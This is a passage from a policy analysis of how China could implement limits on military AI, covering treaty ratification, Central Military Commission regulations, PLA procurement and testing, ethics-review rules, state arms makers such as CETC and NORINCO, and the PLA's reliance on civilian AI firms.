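Under the treaty procedure law of 1990, the Foreign Ministry, alone or with another ministry, prepares China's negotiating position, and the State Council approves it. Political treaties, extradition treaties and any treaty that conflicts with Chinese law then go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress for a decision on ratification, and the president ratifies them. The committee handles such treaties routinely, and its agenda in August 2026 included an extradition treaty with Hungary. On 6 November it voted to ratify the agreement that sets up the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), so China has taken an AI agreement through the whole procedure. Founding an organization presumably demands much less of the PLA than a limit on AI training would.

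The CMC has no formal part in these steps, but the Foreign Ministry would be very unlikely to agree to a treaty on military AI that the CMC hadn't cleared.

Ratifying a treaty binds China toward other countries, but it doesn't automatically give Chinese officials a rule to apply, because the Constitution doesn't settle what rank treaties have in domestic law. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to take "appropriate measures" to implement treaties, but prohibits implementation that harms China's sovereignty, security or public interests. A general could use that prohibition to oppose a limit on military AI.

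Implementing laws can also take decades. At the same November session, the committee passed a law on Antarctic activities, 43 years after China joined the Antarctic Treaty. Ministry rules filled part of the gap in the meantime.

For the armed forces, the measure would normally come from the CMC. The Legislation Law lets it issue military regulations, which must be based on the Constitution and statutes and apply within the armed forces. The service branches and theater commands can issue lower-level rules under them. The CMC doesn't have to publish any of these, so the PLA could have a binding limit on AI that foreigners never see.

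International law holds a state responsible for its army and security services as well as its civilian agencies. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out the rule that the conduct of any state organ counts as the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function, and even if it exceeded its authority or disobeyed orders. Governments and courts widely accept the rule as customary law. The International Court of Justice applied it in 2005, when it held Uganda responsible for what its army had done in Congo. China couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that the PLA belongs to the Party, since the Constitution lists the CMC among the institutions of the state. It also couldn't argue that its AI law exempts the army. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997, a state can't use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty.

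This means a treaty can cover the army, which no Chinese AI law has done so far. But a state is responsible only if it has breached an obligation, and a sentence in a summit readout, like the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, normally creates none. The International Court of Justice did find in 1974 that France had bound itself by public statements that it would stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, because France had intended them to be binding. It would be hard to read that intention into a call for "all countries" to be prudent.

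### One institute, one treaty

Suppose that China and the United States conclude a treaty under which neither state will carry out or allow a training run above 10²⁶ operations. The PLA institute from the earlier example still wants its run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but now has its own computer, with 30,000 chips of the same speed. The run would reach the limit after about 39 days and finish after about 116. Several things would have to happen before anyone ordered the institute to stop.

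1. **Drafting.** The Foreign Ministry and a technical ministry draft the text, and the State Council approves it. This is the CMC's best chance to object, because nobody outside would see it happen. If it wins an exception for national defense, the institute can forget about the treaty.
2. **Signature.** China must now avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, a vague duty that would probably not interrupt anyone's training run.
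3. **Ratification.** The State Council submits the treaty, the Standing Committee votes, and Xi ratifies as president. Once Washington has done the same, the treaty enters into force and covers the institute as a matter of international law.
4. **Civilian rules.** The State Council issues a regulation, or the legislature writes the limit into the AI law. Officials do have some practice with thresholds. The Commerce Ministry has proposed export controls on models with at least 2 trillion parameters that developers trained on "important data", The Straits Times reported. But that proposal counts parameters and restricts sending models abroad, so the drafters would need a new way of counting operations during training. If they also copy Article 95, the institute is outside the regulation.
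5. **A military regulation.** The CMC decides what counts as a single run, whether a run already under way must stop, and which department checks. It could skip this step and go straight to an order.
6. **The order.** The institute's superiors tell its director to stay under 10²⁶. From this point on, someone in the institute would be breaking a Chinese rule by carrying on.

The gap between ratification and the order could matter. If the CMC took seven months over its regulation, the institute could start its run the day after the treaty entered into force and finish three months before the regulation came out. China would be in breach from about day 39, even though nobody in the country had disobeyed an instruction. If the United States found out, it could demand that China stop and, if the breach was serious, suspend its own treaty obligations.

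An MSS laboratory with the same chips would be easier to restrain because the State Council's regulation could cover it directly, without a separate act by the CMC. The regulation would not cover it if the drafters exempted intelligence work or the laboratory convinced regulators that it was only doing research.

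## How does the Central Military Commission govern military AI?

In the treaty example, the last two steps were a military regulation and an order to the institute's director. The offices that would draft these documents work under the CMC and took their present form through reorganizations in 2016 and 2024.

### The organs under the commission

Until January 2016, four general departments ran the PLA. Xi replaced them with 15 smaller organs that report to the CMC, and three of these matter most for AI.

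The Joint Staff Department plans operations and drafts military requirements, the official statements of what the forces need. The Equipment Development Department plans weapons programs for the whole PLA and manages research, testing and buying. The Science and Technology Commission handles research that is too early for a weapons program. It used to be part of the old armaments department and is now a separate CMC body, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for CSET, the Georgetown research center. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who once headed the commission, called "intelligentization" a rare opportunity to overtake competitors "on the curve".

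Two research bodies supply much of the thinking and some of the code for military AI. The Academy of Military Sciences writes doctrine, and the reforms directed it to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) trains technical officers, does research and runs some of China's best-known supercomputers. Since 1 March 2026, new regulations have governed the PLA's work on military theory, including how it plans, registers, shares and releases that work, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026).

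From the end of 2015, the Strategic Support Force combined space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare under one headquarters. In April 2024 Xi split it into the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force. At the founding ceremony he called the Information Support Force a "key pillar" for planning, building and operating the PLA's network information system. In June 2025 the PLA gave the Information Support Force its own university by taking over an NUDT college and raising its rank. The university offers ten majors, including big data and intelligent vision, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026).

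This changes who would receive an order about AI. A promise not to let AI agents attack foreign hospitals would mostly concern the Cyberspace Force, while a rule about which software may connect to the joint network would concern the Information Support Force. Both now report directly to the CMC rather than through the old headquarters, which should make orders quicker to deliver. But no single commander below the CMC is now responsible for the PLA's digital operations as a whole.

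### One project, from requirement to use

Suppose the navy wants software that finds ships in drone video and radar data and recommends which to attack first. The organs' published duties suggest roughly the following steps, though a real project could skip or combine some.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Navy staff describe the need, and the Joint Staff Department weighs it against other services' needs | Navy headquarters or the Joint Staff Department |
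| Research | A team at NUDT or the Academy of Military Sciences shows that the method works, perhaps with Science and Technology Commission money | The funder or the team's institution |
| Development | The Equipment Development Department approves the program, and the navy's equipment department signs a contract with a supplier | Either department |
| Testing | Test units measure performance, then try the software in conditions closer to combat | The test authorities or the Equipment Development Department |
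| Acceptance | Military representatives inspect what the supplier delivers | The representatives, by refusing the product |
| Fielding | Units receive the software and connect it to sensors and networks | The navy, the theater command using it, or the Information Support Force if it runs on the joint network |

Xi, as chairman, can stop it at any point.

Many people involved in PLA procurement and testing could reject an AI system, but most would be checking for specific problems. A military representative checks that the product matches the contract, and a test officer checks whether the software makes errors such as mistaking fishing boats for frigates. Neither has an obvious reason to ask whether the army should have the software at all, so a restraint commitment would have to make one of them responsible for asking.

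The CMC could probably enforce a restraint on AI most easily through testing. It could refuse to pass any targeting system that an officer cannot halt, so the navy would have to require a way to halt the system or the project would fail. A cap on training compute would be harder to enforce. A team at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) may do its largest training run during research, long before anyone tests a finished product, and a funder who approves the project might never ask how many operations the run will take.

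Some software may bypass the route. A staff office that buys a commercial language model or downloads a free one to summarize reports could treat it as office equipment rather than a weapon. Systems can also change after they are fielded. When engineers retrain the ship-finding software on six months of new video, someone has to decide whether it is still the product that passed its tests.

### How a commission rule reaches a factory

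The rules for buying equipment offer a modest precedent. Xi signed interim rules on supervising procurement contracts, which took effect on 20 March 2022 (Xinhua, *Xi signs order on military equipment procurement contracts*, 2022). In 2023 the PLA revised its national military standard for inspecting and accepting equipment (GJB 3677B-2023). The revised standard lists the CMC's rules, by order number, among the documents that inspectors must apply. The Equipment Development Department's contract-supervision bureau proposed the revision, and an army office of military representatives in Chongqing drafted it.

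A rule from Xi can therefore reach inspectors at suppliers' workshops, but it takes time. A companion glossary of contract supervision terms, GJB 11057-2023, was published on 17 July 2023 and took effect that October, about 18 months after the interim rules. A limit on AI training would need the same kind of groundwork.

### What is public about the PLA's own rules

A basic regulation governs the testing of military equipment. According to Xinhua's *Xi signs order on military equipment assessment* (2022), it has 56 articles in 11 chapters, took effect on 10 February 2022 and is "the fundamental rule of relevant work". Grevatt (2022), writing for the defense publisher Janes, gave its title as "Regulations on the Test and Appraisal of Military Equipment" and said it aimed to improve domestic weapons. Neither notice gives test criteria for AI. The EurAsian Times, relaying a Hong Kong newspaper's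 account of new weapons rules, wrote that all new weaponry must be able to cope with AI-driven warfare. This third-hand report describes a demand for capability rather than caution.

The CMC's Science and Technology Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology were among the ten bodies that issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023 and are available in full. Organizations doing sensitive AI research must set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the organization. The committee can suspend or end a project. An annex lists research that also needs a second review by outside experts, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health. An armed drone that picks its own targets fits that description fairly well.

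It is unclear how far the measures reach into the PLA. If a civilian university builds swarm software under a navy contract, its committee reviews the work first. Then a provincial department or a State Council ministry convenes at least five experts, two-thirds of whom must approve, and the university's committee checks on the project at least every six months. NUDT is also a university, so on a plain reading it needs a committee too. But under the measures, provincial departments and State Council ministries convene the experts, and neither supervises NUDT. The university would also have to register the project on the science ministry's platform, which it is unlikely to do for a secret weapon. The measures only direct people to handle matters of national security and state secrets according to the relevant laws.

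The notice issuing the measures went to provinces, State Council bodies and "relevant units", which could include military institutes, but the list of recipients names no PLA command. The CMC commission may have signed because defense research also takes place in civilian laboratories, or because it planned to run parallel reviews inside the army. The measures don't mention military reviewers.

Civilian rules have since become more specific. Ten departments issued trial measures on AI ethics review in April 2026, according to SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026). Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that reviewers must consider whether a system is controllable and trustworthy. Both tests would also suit weapons, and the CMC could adopt them.

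The public evidence on human control of military AI consists mainly of spokesmen's answers. In November 2023 Senior Colonel Wu Qian said China wanted to work with others to ensure that "relevant weapon systems" always remain under human control, according to a Defense Ministry transcript. On 11 March 2026 another spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticized the American military's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran and said that people must take the lead in military applications of AI. The English version of the Defense Ministry's bilingual text adds that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". The Chinese version has no such clause, so its commitment is weaker.

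Neither statement is an order, and the Defense Ministry doesn't command troops. Bresnick wrote in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on exactly how AI fits into them. The CMC may well have internal instructions on when a machine may fire, but a foreign government couldn't tell from these statements what those instructions require.

The CMC's rules apply to a military whose own researchers say it manages data poorly. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy, cited by Bresnick, complained that units still record some military data on paper and seldom digitize it. Other PLA authors wrote that the military keeps poor track of the data it has and lacks standards for collecting and managing it. If Beijing promised to disclose the data used to train its military models, some laboratories might struggle to identify it.

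### What Chinese military authors say about risk

Bresnick first searched China's main academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon" with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". Of the results, 130 dealt with military AI, and he concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using it. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of these, defense-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 had no stated affiliation or came from elsewhere.

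Most authors thought the United States was ahead. They also worried that nobody could explain why a neural network reached its answer, that deceptive inputs could fool it and that people might lose control of it. One article warned against using poorly explainable algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. Several pointed out that a test range can't reproduce every situation an autonomous weapon might meet in a war. China hasn't fought a war in over four decades, so its engineers have little combat data for training AI.

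Most of the scholars Bresnick cites also thought that AI and related technologies could destabilize the balance between the great powers, for instance by encouraging countries to strike first. They still wanted China to build the systems because they saw them as the PLA's best chance of winning.

Bresnick acknowledges that the authors in his sample may not know about secret programs, and that censorship may have removed the sharpest criticism. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that an author who can't safely say "our sensors are bad" will write "we should develop better sensors". That is sensible, but he may have counted some routine calls for more funding as admissions of failure.

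Wang and colleagues covered a later period, January 2024 to July 2025. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries, with 16 academic journals at the core of the sample. They could read only the abstracts of some articles. Most of the research concerned kill chains, the sequence of finding a target, deciding to attack it and hitting it. *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen kill chains.

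These writers do discuss risk, mostly the risk that AI will fail its user. An enemy might feed a system false signals or hide a backdoor in it. A commander might see only the options the software offers, which some call an "information cocoon". Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because a model can't take responsibility for anything, its users have to know its limits and the army has to settle who is accountable.

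Wang and colleagues found little, however, on AI escaping human control, on escalation or on AI helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. Authors who did discuss an arms race tended to blame the other side. Shi Haiming and colleagues at NUDT warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country", which plainly means the United States, to intervene abroad.

The two studies can't show that the PLA stopped worrying about escalation between 2022 and 2024, because they selected their sources differently. Bresnick searched for "strategic stability" and "deterrence", so he was bound to find people who write about them. The RAND team's list includes many engineering journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where an essay on crisis stability would be out of place. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that such work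 may appear only in classified journals, or that the PLA may leave the subject to civilian experts.

The two studies support a narrower conclusion. Chinese military authors have openly discussed unreliable AI for years, and a rule that made weapons easier to test and supervise would have some support among them. There is much less sign of support for a cap on training or a pause, since engineers who complain about scarce data and weak algorithms usually want more data and better algorithms.

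### Does Party control favor restraint?

On one interpretation, the Communist Party has its own reason to limit autonomous weapons, because it insists on absolute command of the army. A drone that chooses its own targets makes a decision the Party would otherwise control, and if it sinks the wrong ship, it may cause a crisis Xi didn't intend. On this view, human control is useful to Beijing whatever Washington does, so a commitment to it would be easy to keep.

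Some support for this comes from the PLA's own press. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), an English-language digest, summarized a *PLA Daily* article in which a naval researcher argued that people would remain integral to unmanned operations, from developing the technology to carrying out the mission. The spokesmen's statements are also consistent with this view. Stokes expects Chinese leaders to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions for much the same reason.

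But the Party also fears that its own officers will weaken its command, and AI could ease that fear. The PLA has long criticized its commanders for "five incapables", which include failing to understand their superiors' intent and failing to make their own decisions. Wang and colleagues think that the PLA might use advanced AI to make up for such weaknesses. Software that turns Beijing's intent into detailed orders for a brigade would strengthen central command. So the Party could want both tight control and extensive use of AI, in which case a limit on large models would work against both.

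The RAND team also found no article devoted to making military AI "politically reliable". If the Party were worried about disobedient AI, one would expect military researchers to write about it. Civilian regulators, by contrast, have spent years on the political content of chatbots, and they penalize AI output that defames the PLA. The PLA may assume that any system it adopts is loyal, or it may discuss the matter in private.

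The opposing reading is that the drive for intelligentized warfare overrides such caution. Xi told the PLA to speed it up in 2017, the five-year plan that began in 2021 included it, and in March 2025 he called for faster development of "new quality combat power", a phrase that covers AI. Chai and Hsieh (2024), researchers at a Taiwanese defense institute, describe intelligentization in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* as a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow its military gap with the United States. They don't expect China to catch up in military AI soon, partly because of American technology restrictions. McGuire's point about China's reluctance to accept limits would then apply to the PLA too.

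The need for speed also favors giving systems more autonomy. A second *PLA Daily* article in the 2022 digest predicted that technology would move armies toward command with a "human on the loop", in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human "in the loop", the system waits for approval each time. Chinese officials could describe either arrangement as human control.

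The first reading is more convincing for nuclear weapons and for any decision to start a war, where Xi would be held personally responsible for a mistake and would probably accept a few minutes' delay for human approval. The second is more convincing for drones, missile defense and cyber operations, where the PLA expects to lose if it is slow. Even there, progress may be slower than the slogans suggest. The RAND team found concrete reports of AI in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions or to make machines fight as a team.

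Human control is hardest to define when a drone loses its radio link. Several of the writers Bresnick read worried that an enemy would jam the connection between a drone and its operator. Some wanted more autonomy so that the drone could continue alone, while others wanted networks that could survive jamming. A Party leader concerned with command should prefer the networks, but they are expensive and an enemy will keep attacking them. The navy still has to specify whether, in the first minute after losing contact, the drone flies home, circles and waits, or continues toward the last target an officer approved. The phrase "human control" doesn't settle this, and the CMC has published no answer.

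## Who supervises the state arms makers that build AI?

If the navy decides what a drone should do in its first minute without a radio link, the engineers who write the software will probably work for a research institute or subsidiary of a defense conglomerate. The conglomerates aren't part of the PLA, so an order within the PLA doesn't automatically apply to them. Four other bodies have power over them, and only one is military.

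### What the conglomerates are building

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The state-owned companies that won the most were the electronics group CETC, the space and missile group CASC, and the land-weapons maker NORINCO. Private firms also won hundreds of awards. The collection leaves out classified purchases, so a missile maker could do a lot of AI work and hardly appear in it.

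CETC makes radars and command networks. In *Overtaking on the Curve?* (2023), a study for a German military university, Lee judged that CETC appeared to be a leader in software that lets drones operate as a swarm. In June 2023 a CETC subsidiary launched a generative model called Xiaoke. According to TechNode's *CETC unveils advanced generative AI model* (2023), the company designed it to help government bodies and businesses with decisions and unspecified "special scenarios".

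Kania (2020) reports in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that CASC sells the CH-4 armed drone abroad and has opened factories for it in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. CASC's drone business also makes the FH-97A, which is meant to team with a crewed fighter. Stokes compared the FH-97A to the American "loyal wingman". The aircraft maker AVIC builds the Wing Loong drone. Its designer called the air force's version "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself if something unexpected happened.

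The other missile group, CASIC, has the best-documented research program. In 2015 one of its institutes began work on recognizing targets with deep learning, combining data from several radars, and compressing neural networks so that they can run on modest hardware, such as the computer inside a missile. In 2016 the same team held a contest for companies and universities on classifying radar targets with AI. A senior CASIC designer said commanders would be able to steer future cruise missiles in real time, give them new tasks in flight, or fire and forget them. A rule on human control might therefore apply to the mode a commander selects rather than the missiles CASIC builds.

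The naval shipbuilders have worked on AI too. In 2018 a subsidiary of the shipbuilder CSIC displayed an unmanned warship, and a CSIC institute later claimed that its software had designed a ship's electrical layout in a day, about 300 times faster than people could.

None of this proves that the PLA uses autonomous weapons. Kania found no direct evidence that it had formally fielded an "AI weapon", and pointed out that nobody can tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it. In early 2024 Stokes still thought that AI had not given any of the PLA's weapons meaningful autonomy. More recent evidence often consists of displays and announcements. In December 2026 the Russian trade site CNews reported that NORINCO was ready to present humanoid combat robots that could work as scouts or clear mines, but robots shown at an exhibition may be far from being deployed in army units.

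### NORINCO and DeepSeek

In February 2025 NORINCO showed an unmanned military vehicle at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi. A Reuters investigation, carried by Taipei Times (2025), called it the Norinco P60 and described it as "powered by DeepSeek" and able to carry out combat-support missions by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes strong language models for anyone to download.

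Asia Times gives a more detailed account, in which NORINCO's part is smaller. The AI came from Landship, an autonomous-driving firm in Chongqing whose founders included experts from Tsinghua University. Landship announced on 27 February that it had put DeepSeek into the vehicle alongside its own civilian self-driving software. The vehicle was called the CS/VP16B at the fair. Landship's sister company, IDriverPlus, had agreed in October 2024 to develop unmanned rescue vehicles with a NORINCO subsidiary in Harbin.

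The self-driving software presumably does the steering, since a language model is poorly suited to avoiding ditches at 50 kilometers an hour. DeepSeek probably interprets instructions and helps with planning.

Landship also wrote a white paper with Huawei's vehicle-computing business on military uses of DeepSeek. It set goals for 2025. By March, DeepSeek's R1 model was to run on Huawei's vehicle computer and assist with decisions. By June, DeepSeek's language software was to run on two small chips. Drones using DeepSeek would follow in September, and by December they were to identify camouflaged targets. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for chips of that size, so the June version must have been a much smaller model. The white paper was promotional, and its goals are not evidence that any of this was achieved.

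Reuters could not confirm that companies had built all the products in the patents and tenders it reviewed, and neither NORINCO nor DeepSeek responded to its questions. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military. That may be true, but the P60 isn't good evidence for it, since Landship could have downloaded the model without asking anyone.

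A restraint commitment would be hard to apply to the P60 because three companies had a part in it. An order to NORINCO could keep the vehicle out of its catalog, but Landship would still have the software and could offer it to another manufacturer.

### Four masters

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) owns the arms conglomerates on behalf of the central government. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), an agency under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, regulates them.

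| Body | Relationship to the conglomerates | How it could stop an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| SASAC | Owner, for the State Council | Forbid the spending, or mark managers down for it |
| SASTIND | Regulator, under the industry ministry | Refuse an approval or a license |
| CMC | Customer, through its equipment department | Refuse to sign a contract or accept the product |
| Party leadership | Appoints and removes the top executives | Tell the chairman to stop |

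SASTIND's forerunner combined some of these roles. It was founded in 1982 and answered to both the State Council and the CMC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. It could have passed a joint decision straight to the arms industry. In 1998 the government gave the military part of the office's work to the PLA's armaments department and left the industrial part with civilians. The State Council and the CMC now have to either agree on a joint order or issue separate ones.

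The civilian half can still send guidance to the whole industry at once. In 2007 it sent guidance on private firms' participation in defense work to "all defense industry group companies", according to CSET's translation, *Guiding Opinions on the Participation of the Non-Publicly Owned Sector*. It could send a limit on AI training to the same recipients.

A bribery case suggests that SASTIND has power over approvals people need. In August 2026 a court sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy director, to ten years in prison for taking more than 55 million yuan, according to The Straits Times' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026). He had also run SASTIND's center for reviewing military projects, and the court found that he had helped people with administrative approvals and equity investments. The case is also a reason to doubt that SASTIND would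 apply a limit on AI honestly.

SASTIND is unusual among Chinese defense bodies because it also works with foreigners. It coordinates China's international cooperation on nuclear power and space, according to China's State Council (2014). Zhang (2026) reported in *China targets face of international space cooperation in corruption crackdown* that investigators opened a case in June 2026 against Bian Zhigang, the public face of China's space diplomacy. SASTIND's experience with foreign cooperation might be useful in talks on military AI, but its top priority is supplying the army.

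SASAC has mostly used its authority over AI to promote it. In July 2025 it helped guide the launch of a shared AI platform for state-owned and private companies, led by the telecom operator China Mobile, according to China Daily's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025). In June 2026 SASAC and the industry ministry told central state-owned companies to choose at least 10 settings for trying out humanoid robots. They wanted on the order of ten thousand robots at work by the end of the year, according to a weekly bulletin from a Chinese industrial-cybersecurity research center. A limit on AI would also need a number and a deadline, so the two bodies could probably issue one through the same channel.

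The CMC's power depends on its being the customer. Suppose a CETC institute wants to train a large model to analyse radar signals. If the PLA is paying, the CMC can write a limit on training into the contract and have military representatives check it. If CETC pays from its own profits and hopes to sell the model to the army later, there is no contract to limit the training. The CMC could announce that it won't buy the model, which would discourage most managers but not prevent the training. SASAC could block the spending if CETC described the project honestly in its budget.

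The Communist Party's central personnel department chooses the top executives of the large state arms conglomerates, and Party investigators can remove them. In February 2025, for example, the Party expelled Tan Ruisong, the former head of the aircraft maker AVIC, for corruption. The Straits Times' *China removes 3 lawmakers with defence-sector ties after top general probed* reported that his successor, Zhou Xinmin, lost his seat in the legislature a year later and that Zhou's name is no longer on the company's website. State media gave no reason for Zhou's removal.

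### Who would pass the order on

The industry ministry is the most plausible civilian body to pass AI limits on to the arms makers, because it co-signs AI rules for companies and also supervises SASTIND. A written instruction from the Party leadership would be faster and harder to ignore, and managers who have seen two heads of AVIC purged would be unlikely to argue with it. But the purges could also make managers afraid of missing the army's modernization targets, so without a written order their safest choice is to keep building.

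The CMC's equipment planners and SASTIND would probably resist most strongly, since their job is to get better weapons to the PLA. SASAC has less interest in weapons, but it would have reason to object to a cap on training that stopped state-owned companies from competing with private ones. The conglomerates would lose sales.

Resistance would also depend on the kind of restraint. CASC would lose contracts under a pause on new models, but it would lose little from a rule that an operator must be able to recall a drone, a feature foreign customers would presumably want too.

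A Chinese promise about how the PLA uses AI wouldn't prevent CASC from selling a more autonomous CH-4 drone to another army, so a commitment would have to cover exports separately. SASTIND and the CMC's equipment department share control over arms exports and could refuse to license a drone that nobody can call back. But they would need instructions to do so, and a promise that mentions only China's own forces wouldn't provide them.

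### Where civilian AI rules apply

State ownership doesn't exempt a conglomerate from the CAC's rules for services offered to the public. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* says that "any company or organization" that launches AI tools with a potentially significant impact must register them.

Through a subsidiary, CETC is the controlling shareholder of Hikvision, a Shenzhen-listed company that is one of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras. Hikvision controls a company that sells home cameras. If that company added a chatbot built on DeepSeek to its app, the chatbot would probably have to go through the CAC. The Guangzhou city government's guide to filing AI models describes a registration track for public services that use a model the CAC has already filed. If Hikvision sold a police bureau software that finds one face among a million, it wouldn't have to register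 that service, because the public can't use it. CETC wouldn't have to register Xiaoke either, as long as it sells it only to ministries and companies for their own use.

A stock exchange listing makes some information public, including a subsidiary's revenue, research spending and main products. But Chinese rules let arms companies withhold or disguise information that would reveal state secrets, so annual reports are more useful for learning about Hikvision's cameras than about a radar institute's targeting software.

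If a general AI law had a military exclusion like the one in the scholars' draft, a conglomerate such as CETC could train a large model under a military contract, outside any cap, and then make a civilian version with much less computing power. Regulators would see only the small second step. To prevent this, any cap would have to include the computing operations used to train the original model, whoever paid for them.

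### Could a conglomerate train a frontier model?

There is no public evidence that any conglomerate has trained a frontier model. CETC has put a general-purpose model, Xiaoke, on the market, but this does not show that it trained a model near the frontier from scratch. The contracts also suggest modest projects. Of the PLA awards that McFaul and colleagues collected, 2,090 gave a value, and these totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each on average. In the tenders that Reuters saw, PLA buyers asked for other companies' models. A dozen tenders indicated the use of DeepSeek, and one referred to Alibaba's Qwen.

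Finding staff is probably the harder problem. Lee cites a 2020 Chinese government projection that the country would be short of 480,000 skilled AI workers in 2022, with the worst shortage among the best researchers. He also found that the PLA struggled to compete with civilian employers for talent. State arms makers probably have the same difficulty, since they can't easily match a private laboratory's pay or let their engineers publish freely. The projection predates the large growth of Chinese AI companies, which have trained many more people but also hire them.

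The evidence on chips is thinner. Reuters found 35 patent applications in two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100, a chip Washington had barred from sale to China in 2022, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The applicants were academics at NUDT and at seven universities with close defense ties, so the count is weak evidence about the conglomerates. The patents also don't show how many chips anyone had. An Nvidia spokesman said China had more than enough domestic chips for its military applications. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but Lee also thought military uses would need relatively few chips.

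A few chips wouldn't be enough to train a frontier model, though. A conglomerate with 500 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need more than six years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

The conglomerates could change this if the leadership wanted them to. They have large revenues, and the Party could assign them researchers and computers from elsewhere. Giving the job to a civilian laboratory that already has the researchers and computers would be simpler. Classified purchases could hide either choice.

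Adapting a downloaded model takes very little computing power. A team could retrain one on radar reports with 10²² operations, in under six hours on those 500 chips. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would not apply to that work.

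## Would limits on civilian AI firms reach the military?

If the PLA relies on civilian firms for its best AI models, limits on those firms might slow it too, even if no rule mentions the military. A conglomerate's engineers can quickly retrain a downloaded model, but in China a civilian company usually trains the original. This gives some reason to doubt the common view that limits on civilian firms would not affect the PLA.

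### The argument

The case rests on four claims:

1. Civilian companies and universities train China's most capable models, and the military doesn't.
2. The PLA uses these models, or the suppliers' staff and computers, for work it cares about.
3. A limit would really stop the suppliers from making something better.
4. The PLA couldn't replace what it lost by training its own models or by paying for the work somewhere outside the limit.

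McFaul and Bresnick made a similar argument in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* in April 2026, when Congress was considering tighter controls on selling AI chips to China. After reviewing thousands of PLA procurement documents, they concluded that slowing China's frontier AI by restricting its compute would "ultimately also hamper" the PLA's use of advanced AI.

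Beijing can't waive American export controls on chips, but if it capped its own AI companies, its leaders could quietly exempt one that was working for the army. That makes it harder to show that a Chinese cap would hold back military work than to show that the export controls would.

McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories and not the government are developing China's most capable models. The Pentagon also credited the commercial and academic sectors with narrowing China's gap with American language models in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

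### What the PLA buys from private firms and universities

CSET's 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning* identified 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned arms makers published in 2020. AI was a small fraction of what they bought, and most of that AI probably didn't need a frontier model.

McFaul and colleagues (2025) studied 2,857 contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organizations, and looked closely at the 338 organizations that won at least two. Of these, 243, or 72 percent, were companies that don't describe themselves as state-owned. Two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The 243 companies won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned firms did and more than the 423 won by the 55 universities and research institutes.

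The state-owned firms won the most by value, $242.9 million, or about 63 percent of the known total for the 338 suppliers. The private companies won 26 percent and the research institutions 11 percent. These shares are rough, because more than a third of the research contracts and about a fifth of the others have no published value. Some of the "private" companies probably have state ties that they don't mention on their websites.

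The private companies sold quite varied things:

- iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one for translating speech and another for helping commanders make decisions.
- PIESAT, a satellite-data company, won a contract worth $572,622 for a system to analyse large data sets with AI.
- Sichuan Tengden won six AI contracts. It has also sold the Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, in one of the first known cases of a Chinese company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system.

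Nearly half of the research contracts went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with long-standing military ties, but ordinary civilian universities also won some. According to Chin in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15, and its tasks included tracking fast-moving targets with layers of AI models and quickly generating designs for underwater drones. Tsinghua University won seven.

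These figures show that the PLA relies on civilian suppliers, but that alone is weak evidence that limits on civilian AI firms would reach the military. A training cap would not affect Tengden's drones or stop a professor in Shanghai from writing tracking software, which takes skilled people and perhaps a few dozen chips. The cap would constrain the PLA only if it depends on the handful of companies that train very large models.

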